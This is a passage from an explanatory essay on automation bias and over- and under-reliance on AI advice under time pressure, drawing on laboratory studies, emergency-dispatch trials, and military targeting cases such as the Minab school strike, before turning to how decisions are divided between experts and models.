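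Much of that rise may have been sensible. Working alone, the pathologists missed the true figure by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. If the AI's typical error was the same as an unhurried pathologist's, the formula above would put the best weight on the AI's estimate at 0.50 without the countdown and about 0.56 with it, almost exactly the increase the researchers measured. The AI also seems to have reduced the effect of hurrying, since the average error with its help was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it.

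The AI's advice also made some estimates worse, which is not visible in the averages. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as wrong if it fell on the wrong side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, about 7 per cent, a pathologist who had been right alone switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also fell. In another 29, the AI's advice corrected a pathologist's mistake. The harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 each. Those made under the countdown missed the true value by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 19 for the others, but with so few cases that difference could easily be chance.

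The two-week gap weakens the design. People who judge the same image twice often give different answers even without advice, so some of the apparent movement towards the AI may have been ordinary inconsistency.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect among online workers, who prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by matching symptoms against a list of rules. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine in about 60 per cent of puzzles, a second-best one in 20 per cent and a wrong one in 20 per cent. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that people accepted. To create time pressure, they set a 60-second clock for each puzzle, although people could overrun it.

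In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the clock throughout or without it. Each cell below gives the result without the clock, then with it. Choosing a second-best medicine earned half a mark.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66%, 51% | 86, 44 | – |
| Recommendation shown with the puzzle | 77%, 74% | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
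| Recommendation shown after a first answer | 79%, 76% | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

When the recommendation appeared with the puzzle, time pressure raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only 3. The AI fell short of the best answer in about 40 of every 100 puzzles, so the rise in over-reliance meant accepting about seven more bad recommendations per 100 puzzles. Some of these lost only half a mark, and a hurried person would have got some of those puzzles wrong anyway. Among people with no AI, time pressure lowered accuracy by 15 points.

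The table also shows why a small loss of accuracy can be worth accepting. At these speeds, a person would earn about 22 marks in 20 minutes if they saw the recommendation first, and about 17 if they had to answer before seeing it. An emergency control room with a queue of calls might prefer the faster arrangement. For a single pit call, saving 14 seconds matters only if the slower answer would come after the car had passed the pit entry.

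An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, switched time pressure on and off every five minutes. Over-reliance was 51 per cent without time pressure and 56 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked under time pressure kept hurrying after it was removed, so the two conditions differed less than the researchers had intended. A team that practises only under time pressure might also hurry decisions for which it has plenty of time.

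### When people answer first

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two luggage-screening experiments in which the effect of time pressure depended on whether an automated aid gave its advice before or after people inspected the X-ray image. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image, and worked alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. When the advice came before the inspection, the shorter limit made people less accurate whether or not they had an aid. When it came afterwards, the shorter limit reduced accuracy only for people working alone. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

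Other researchers have read this work in opposite ways. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as a case of people relying less on automation when time is short. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) cites it as one where people agreed with many wrong recommendations. Both could be true, since someone can reject good advice and accept bad advice in the same session.

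Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) studied time pressure before and after the advice separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants gave a first answer to a spatial puzzle or a counting task, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The effect of shortening the time for the first answer depended on the task. Participants generally tended to keep their first answers, and having less time after seeing the suggestion made them less likely to follow it.

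Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, limited only the time before the first answer. They showed 129 online participants pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After the photographs disappeared, participants answered, saw a simulated face-recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer in their own time. Participants knew the system was right in 92.3 per cent of cases. They changed their answer for 17.7 per cent of the pairs they had seen for two seconds and 14.8 per cent of those they had seen for ten.

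The advice raised accuracy from 65 to 79 per cent overall, and helped most with the two-second pairs. But a participant who accepted every verdict would have scored 92 per cent. Participants could fall short of that score only by rejecting correct verdicts, so the whole shortfall was under-reliance. Judging by the published counts, participants switched only about half the time when their first answer was wrong and the system was right.

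Participants also gave up right answers when the system was wrong. Their accuracy on those pairs fell by 44 per cent after two seconds' viewing, 45 per cent after five and 31 per cent after ten. The larger falls at the two shorter limits may reflect more over-reliance under pressure, but they could also be due to chance, because the system made only two mistakes at each time limit. Results from an earlier version that Hua and colleagues ran with easier photographs were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

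### Raising the stakes

Deadlines usually come with something to lose, but Haduong and Smith (2024) tested the two pressures separately in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 302 online workers to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, a task at which people do little better than guessing. Participants answered, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. A right answer earned 50 cents. For some reviews, a wrong answer also cost them 80 cents. For others, they earned the 50 cents only if they finished within 30 seconds.

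The time limit hurt performance more than the threat of losing money did. Participants finished the timed reviews in about 20 seconds, compared with 30 when they had no limit. They rushed even though they had time left, and their accuracy fell. Among those who also saw an explanation of the advice, over-reliance and under-reliance were both higher with the time limit, although the statistical analysis did not confirm either increase. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

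When a mistake cost money, participants spent 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer on the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Extra care could not help much because participants had little idea what a fake review looked like, and Haduong and Smith had chosen the reviews so that the AI was right exactly half the time. Experts who know what to check might benefit more from being careful, and stakes of 80 cents are a poor proxy for the stakes in a race or in treating a patient whose life is at risk.

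### Why the results differ

One likely explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer that comes to mind. Adjusting that answer takes effort, and people stop adjusting sooner when time is short. If the model's recommendation is on the screen from the start, it becomes the starting point, and hurried people stay close to it. This fits the rise in over-reliance that Swaroop and colleagues measured. It also fits the results of *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), in which people predicted students' performance with an AI's help. Participants with less time moved less far from the AI's prediction, while those with relevant knowledge were better at moving away from it.

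People who have already given an answer start from that answer. Comparing it with the model's takes time, so they tend to keep their own when they have little time left, as Cao and colleagues found.

Cutting the time for the first answer works differently, because it leaves people less sure of that answer and gives them more reason to change it. In the face-matching experiment, participants who had been guessing switched to a right verdict in 30 per cent of cases, compared with only 7 per cent for those who had felt certain.

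A racing team could make either mistake during the same safety car period. A strategist who looks at the forecast before forming a plan, with four seconds to decide, will probably accept it. A team that settled its plan five laps earlier, as Red Bull did in China, may not have time to notice that the forecast has since changed.

People also differ in how much they over-rely on a model. Swaroop and colleagues could predict who would over-rely in the second half of a session from their behavior in the first. The half of participants who over-relied less were more accurate than both people with no AI and the AI alone, with or without time pressure. Under time pressure, the other half were more accurate than people with no AI, but not more accurate than the AI alone. Personality questionnaires were little help in predicting which half someone belonged to. An average for a whole control room can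 therefore hide the difference between an operator who accepts nearly all of the model's advice and one who checks it.

### Soldiers with four seconds to decide

There is less military evidence. Salatino and colleagues had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels act as drone operators, with either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. In half of the conditions, an AI's recommendation appeared after they had read the details. The researchers reported no effect of the time limit or the AI on how often participants attacked. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2 per cent where it was clearly wrong, and 60 per cent where a military gain came with a risk to civilians or infrastructure.

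Participants felt less responsible when they had the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. It was 73 when they had 15 seconds and 71 when they had 4. Salatino and colleagues think this supports the idea that time pressure leads to over-reliance. But they did not report how often participants followed wrong recommendations, and people can feel less responsible for a decision without making it differently.

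An experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), which Salatino and colleagues summarise, gives more direct evidence on over-reliance. Participants accepted or rejected automated advice on which uncrewed vehicles to assign to missions, and they caught fewer of its mistakes when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. Neither task involved as many recommendations as a headquarters may have to approve in wartime.

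### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

Emergency dispatch provides a test on real decisions by trained staff. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from what the caller says and talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which keeps blood moving by pressing on the chest. Each minute without CPR lowers the chance of survival by about 10 per cent, according to The Ottawa Hospital's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?*

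*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen et al., 2021) tested a model that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the computer randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could follow or ignore the alert. The trial ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019, so the model is old by current standards.

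Across 169,049 calls, the model detected 85 per cent of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent. But showing dispatchers the model's alerts did not clearly improve their performance.

| Confirmed cardiac arrests that the model detected | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert suppressed (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
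| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

Chance could account for all of these differences. The alerts could have had so little effect for several reasons, and the trial cannot separate them.

Alerts could not have improved recognition much, because the comparison covers only arrests that the model detected, and dispatchers already recognised 90.5 per cent of those without an alert. Even if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference that Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect. A rough calculation from their counts gives a plausible range from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible.

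About 82 per cent of the calls the model flagged were also not confirmed cardiac arrests, and a dispatcher who has seen several false alarms for every real arrest has good reason to doubt the next alert. But a false alarm does much less harm than a missed arrest. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that following every alert would have meant recognising 54 more arrests and sending 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest. Ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have increased by 2.7 per cent. A service might well accept that many extra responses, but it would have to decide beforehand, because a dispatcher cannot weigh this up during a call.

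The alert came about 20 seconds before dispatchers usually recognised an arrest, but they did not use that time, perhaps because they were waiting for the caller to say whether the patient was breathing. In 22 of the 318 calls, they never recognised the arrest despite the alert, which is the most serious form of under-reliance. Dispatchers recognised more than 90 per cent of these arrests but began CPR instructions in fewer than two-thirds of them. This suggests another limit, since a better detector does not change what happens between recognition and instruction.

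A Canadian team led from The Ottawa Hospital plans to test a newer system in several emergency call centres, where call-takers will work with it in some periods and without it in others. Its display will show the likelihood of a cardiac arrest and the reasons for that estimate. The team will measure survival as well as recognition. Christian Vaillancourt, who leads the study, says early testing points to an improvement in survival of about 5 per cent, but the trial has no results yet. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (September 2026), Lee, Kim and Chang reviewed the field and concluded that such systems still need testing in real conditions before routine use. Another approach is to have an AI agent coach the bystander directly. Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* describes one such agent, which researchers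 have tested in simulated emergencies.

### From single volunteers to trained teams

Most of these experiments tested one person at a screen, often an online worker who had learned the task a few minutes earlier. Experience probably reduces reliance. Among the pathology staff, those with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower for reliance on the AI, on the scale from 0 to 1, than those with under five. Lower reliance protects experts from a poor model but makes them slower to benefit from a good one. Experience does not always bring skill. Hua and colleagues note that some people who compare faces for a living are no better at it than beginners.

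The deadlines were artificial too. Pathologists hurry because specimens pile up, not because each one has a countdown. In the alien puzzles, everything a person needed was on the screen, so nobody had private information such as a driver's report of rain. A team can also divide the work, with one person checking the forecast while another prepares the order. This might catch more of the model's mistakes or use up the few seconds available. None of these experiments tested a whole team with and without a deadline, so the size of the effect in a race control room or a headquarters is unknown.

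The age of the models matters more in some studies than in others. Swaroop and colleagues set the accuracy of their simulated AI, so a newer model would not change what their experiment shows about an adviser that is right about 70 per cent of the time. The Copenhagen system and the pathology detector were real systems that predate 2025. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reported the pathology experiment about 16 months before the fuller analysis appeared.

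As a model becomes more accurate, rejecting its right recommendations accounts for a larger share of people's mistakes. Suppose a hurried person follows 60 per cent of recommendations, whatever their quality. With a model that is right 70 times in 100, that person follows 18 wrong recommendations and rejects 28 right ones. With a model that is right 95 times in 100, the figures are 3 and 38. Real people adjust to a model's record, though often too little, as the face-matching results show. A team that installs a much more accurate model and trains its staff only to resist it could cause more errors through under-reliance than it prevents.

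## What happens when recommendations arrive faster than people can check them?

A pit-stop model gives a strategist one recommendation to judge. A targeting system can give the same few reviewers hundreds in a day, and the deadline then applies to the whole list. The average time for each check is

*checking time per item = reviewers × time available ÷ items*

Suppose ten reviewers each have eight hours to check a list of 100 proposed targets. That gives them 48 minutes per target. If a model lengthens the list to 1,000, the same reviewers have 4.8 minutes per target. That may be enough to confirm that the coordinates match the description, but not to find a recent satellite image, search for public information about the building and ask someone who knows the area. If those checks take 30 minutes per target, checking all 1,000 would take 500 hours, which would require 63 reviewers instead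 of ten.

The ten could also check 160 targets properly and approve the other 840 without reading them. The average would still be 4.8 minutes, so you can't tell from the average whether anyone looked at a particular target.

The amount of checking needed depends on how many options people intend to use. The tools in the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment generated far more options than people did, but a crew that needs one good plan can ignore most of them. A headquarters that intends to strike every target on its list has to check them all.

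If a team can check 40 recommendations an hour and a model produces 60, the backlog grows by 20 an hour. After five hours, 100 items are waiting, and a new one will wait two and a half hours. A commander who cannot accept that delay has to find more reviewers, drop some items or shorten the checks. Shortening the checks is the easiest option and the hardest for outsiders to notice. It is also risky because people under time pressure may accept more wrong recommendations if they see them before forming their own view, as some laboratory studies found.

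### Why another approval may not add a check

Requiring a second approval can make the problem worse by leaving less time for each check. If the same ten reviewers give both approvals, they have 2,000 checks to do and 2.4 minutes for each. A commander who personally approves all 1,000 targets in eight hours has about 29 seconds for each.

Extra reviewers help only if they can see the mistake. Suppose a target file contains an error and three reviewers each have a 50 per cent chance of catching it. If their chances are independent, the error gets past all three one time in eight. But if the file is consistent and only an outside source would expose the error, reviewers who read only the file can't find it. All three will approve the target, and the third may feel more confident after seeing two earlier signatures. Similarly, pairing an expert with a model doesn't help catch the mistakes they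 both make.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described the causes in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although a preliminary military review found that its forces probably carried out the strike.

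There is no final death toll, and sources differ. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), a legal commentary on the mission's report, gives at least 156. Iranian state media reported 168, a figure that appears in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights organisation, put the toll at 175 or more in March.

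The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force. Satellite images show that the walls and entrances separating it from the base were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Military Times.

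American records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the military's main targeting database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. This was an especially wasteful case of private information, because the organisation already had the fact it needed but the people choosing targets could not see it.

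Old imagery may have contributed. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Age alone can't explain that, because images taken seven years before the strike would date from about 2019, after the walls and the painted playground had appeared in commercial images. Either the military's images were poorer than the commercial ones, or the people who looked at them saw the military site they expected.

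### From an old record to a recommended target

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command, which carried out the attack, planned it with Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose targets, plan strikes and coordinate forces. Staff entered the Minab site, still under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken staff hours in past conflicts, but people involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

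The site then went through the kill chain, the military's term for the steps from intelligence to the launch of a weapon. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally take part. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout. If every reviewer took that classification from the same record, the number of reviewers made little difference.

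Some Central Command personnel also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. This expectation is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated cue without enough checking, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users often understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract. Palantir and the military could therefore each assume that the other was checking the data.

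Two further checks might have exposed the error. One was a review by specialists in civilian harm, who map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams across the Pentagon by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. If ten specialists had each worked 24 hours over two or three days, they would have had about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. One specialist would have had less than a minute and a half. Planners did not involve the team, so it never reviewed the Minab file. The review had become routine but was not mandatory, and the officials were unsure whether it would have raised doubts about the site.

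The other possible check was target vetting, an optional process for testing whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is unclear whether Central Command used it. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that the system grew out of, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career in which the military could barely fill posts as early as 2017, so the shortage of reviewers began well before the war.

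Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence, look for reasons to disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published how many errors the functions miss or how many false alarms they raise. Reviewers now have more reason to expect Maven to catch stale information, so they may be less inclined to check for themselves.

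### Why strike counts do not measure review time

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't measure the time spent on each target, because the military had listed many of them long before the war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reports that Central Command maintains a target list compiled over decades. Reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

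The formula requires the number of reviewers and the hours they worked, and neither is public. If 50 people each spent 24 hours on a final review of 1,000 targets, each target could get an average of 72 minutes of one person's time. With five people, the average would be about seven minutes. The New Indian Express reports that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, leaving planners only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. That schedule is still compressed, though it allows much more than 86 seconds per target.

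The list's age also weakens the argument that haste alone caused the error. The record on Minab had been out of date for most of a decade, and reviewers had failed to correct it several times in calmer periods. Haste in February probably removed a last chance to notice the error. More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look beyond the record, for example by comparing new satellite images with old ones or searching for the school online.

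### The dispute over blame

Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed intelligence work done by people. The United States normally chooses fixed targets in advance, they reasoned, so planners would have picked the compound from a list that people had built and lawyers had examined. AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. On this view, people missed changes in satellite imagery and failed to put public information about the school into the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

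In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for Maven, saying it had recommended the school site as a target. The officials in the matching Los Angeles Times account said that some personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI. They also blamed the old record, the shortened schedule and the cuts to civilian-harm teams, and described the disaster as an accumulation of small decisions.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. In both, people failed to update a record, but the accounts differ over whether the software only carried the error forward or also made people less likely to find it. Albergotti's sources mostly described what would usually happen to such a target and could not say whether reviewers had asked for a closer look at Minab. The later sources took part in the inquiry, so they were better placed to know, but they spoke anonymously and said they could share only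 limited information. The Pentagon has not published its report, so others cannot check the sources' claims against it.

Reports also differ on what the language model inside Maven did. Albergotti describes Anthropic's Claude as scanning and summarising documents, while The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account establishes what Claude did with the Minab file. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. That could be true under either account, because a person can approve a target that software recommended.

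The UN mission did not have the Pentagon's findings either. It interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and videos, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. In its report, A/HRC/63/61, published in September, the mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. That is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires for a conviction. The experts found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile that was aimed at the neighbouring base and missed.

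On verification, the mission concluded that the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. The mission had to infer what American planners knew because Washington did not answer its requests for information. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Lawyers have also questioned the argument. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

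The UN mission found that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If so, planners may have acted partly on a recent tip, which they had less time to check than information about a fixed building. The Pentagon's records could settle much of the dispute if they showed when the site was added to the first day's list, how Maven ranked it, who opened the file and for how long.

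### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident on 18 September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii had used a chatbot to examine the ship's manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo.

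The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce the report, and called off the operation. One source told CNN that it had "almost started a war".

A human check did work here, but only after several people had acted on the report without checking it. The standard format probably made them less likely to check, because it made a chatbot's guess look like ordinary analysis. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, gave a similar explanation to Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. She said that bad intelligence officers had always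 failed to question their data, and that AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder for anyone to see where the data came from.

CNN's account relies on anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. Officials familiar with the military's systems said there is no single standard for checking AI output, so an officer who receives such a report cannot assume that anyone has checked it.

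### Lavender and the early use of Maven

The clearest description of people approving recommendations without checking them comes from the war in Gaza. +972 Magazine, an Israeli outlet, reported on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify suspected Hamas members as targets. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. According to Keating's summary, the outlet found that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that the system was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time.

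An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 an hour, but has almost no chance of learning anything about a target that the system did not supply. With an error rate of 10 per cent, 18 of those 180 would be wrong. The rejection rate is a simple test of such a process. If 10 recommendations in every 100 are wrong and reviewers reject only one, at least nine wrong ones get through, however careful the reviewers think they are.

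Shabibi (2026) examines a longer period in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian casualties. In December 2017, the US military introduced Project Maven's early software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to search drone video for people and vehicles. Airwars reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased afterwards and that there was no evidence the software had reduced it.

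This kind of comparison can cast doubt on the claim that AI made strikes noticeably safer, but it cannot show that AI caused the increase. Commanders may also have launched more strikes, worked under different rules or fought in more populated places, and investigators may have become better at recording deaths. Comparing strikes that used Maven's algorithms with others from the same months would be more informative, but outsiders cannot do this because the number of strikes that used them is still classified. Even that comparison could still mislead if commanders used the software on harder cases.

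Shabibi also describes a 2019 case from Syria that shows how better detection can lead to harm. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat lost an arm, and his two friends died. Barakat said they had been on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected the vehicle, but this didn't establish whether the people in it were a threat, and the commander had little time to find out.

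### The case for speed and better data

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that AI helps personnel process vast amounts of information quickly while people make the final decisions about what to attack and when. There is a good argument that this should reduce mistakes. The analyst's note on Minab never reached the people choosing targets because it was in a separate system, and software that searched both systems could have shown it to them. Some targeting specialists want software to compare targeting data automatically with public services such as Google Maps, so that a person looks at any site where they disagree.

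By the formula, if software cross-checks 1,000 targets and flags 40, ten reviewers working eight hours each could spend two hours on each flagged target instead of under five minutes on every target. The gain depends on the software using a source other than the record being checked. A program that only rereads an outdated database will approve a school as a target, just as the people did, whereas a public map has different errors and may show the school.

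Speed can also create time for checking. If Maven takes minutes to prepare a list that used to take hours, staff can spend the time saved checking it. They can also use that time for a longer list or an earlier attack, and in February the administration wanted a large assault quickly.

In some situations, waiting is dangerous. A crew defending against missiles would be too slow to stop any of them if it studied each one for half an hour. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, points out that AI can help decide which incoming drones and missiles to deal with first, verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery.

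Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which can be safer on average even though a single accident turns the public against them. Albergotti also warns that automation could make deadly errors at scale. Automation can lower the error rate and still lead to more mistakes if it increases the number of strikes enough. For example, a force that strikes 300 targets with a 2 per cent error rate makes six mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but raises the number of strikes to 1,000, the force makes ten.

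### What an approval button proves

At a hearing in September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the U.S. House of Representatives considered whether human approval amounts to control, and heard from specialists in military AI and human rights. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, in testimony reported by Military Times. She said that AI in Ukraine had shortened some decisions from hours to minutes, and doubted that a person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time to stop it.

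The commission opened with a case in which a human check worked. In Kirkuk in 2004, an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. Ellison made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told the squad to hold fire. The men were the brothers of a bridegroom, celebrating a wedding. Ellison had only moments to decide, but could see the man's panic, which no target file would have contained, and had the authority to act on it. A reviewer at a headquarters may have more time but know only what is on the screen.

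Pentagon policy requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. A signature shows who gave approval but little about the judgment behind it. Mysyshyn wanted tests under realistic time pressure to measure whether operators can interrupt a system and whether investigators can trace its decisions afterwards. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, warned that investigators may struggle to reconstruct how a complex model reached a particular recommendation.

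Even basic records are missing. Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, and called for reviews of whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets correctly. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general had found that the department's civilian-harm programme had lost staff and the funding for its data platform. The Pentagon must report civilian casualties to Congress every year, but the law does not specifically require it to say whether AI contributed to an incident. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding that information to the reports.

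## How should a decision be divided between expert and model?

If reviewers cannot check every recommendation properly, an organisation has to choose which decisions need a person and which it can leave to a model. Engineers call this function allocation and have argued about it since 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each do better.

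### From a list of strengths to levels of automation

Fitts and nine co-authors thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large memory, reasoning from examples to general rules, and exercising judgment. They thought machines were better at quick and powerful movement, routine repetition, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculation, and doing many things at once. Applying the list literally would mean automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list as a simple theory that captures the main reason for automating anything.

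Much of the human column is now out of date. Databases hold more facts than any person can, software recognises patterns in X-rays, and the race-strategy model RSRL learned the undercut by trial and error. Fitts and his co-authors expected something like this, and warned that they could not foresee what future machines would do. Dekker and Woods, two critics whom de Winter and Dodou discuss, rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths, because automating a task changes what people are good at. For instance, a strategist who no longer estimates gaps by hand may become worse at noticing when the system shows a false one.

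*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the two columns with a set of scales. It splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers set the level of automation for each one separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. For a pit stop, the levels might be as follows:

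| Function | Who or what does it | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Sensors and the timing stream, plus the driver's radio reports | High, except for what only people notice |
| Analysing it | A simulation predicts the rest of the race and ranks the options | High |
| Choosing | The strategist accepts or rejects the recommendation | Low, because nothing happens without approval |
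| Acting | The driver enters the pit lane and the crew changes the tyres | Almost none |

If a team let the model call the driver in unless the strategist objected, only the third row would change. The separate rows also help describe the failure at Minab. Software had sped up the analysis there but not the upkeep of the records behind it, and keeping a person in charge of the choice could not make up for that.

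Parasuraman and colleagues judge a level of automation first by its effect on the people who work with it, then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. The effect on people is hard to predict. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, accept that such schemes may not describe what people do in complex systems. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's disappointing results to designers fixing its type and level in advance. The strategist may be better placed to decide on one lap and the model on the next, so a fixed level will sometimes be wrong.

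### Sending each case to whoever should lose less

Computer scientists have turned this into a rule that a program can apply case by case, called learning to defer. In its simplest form, the program hands a case to the expert if

*E(x) + D(x) < M(x)*

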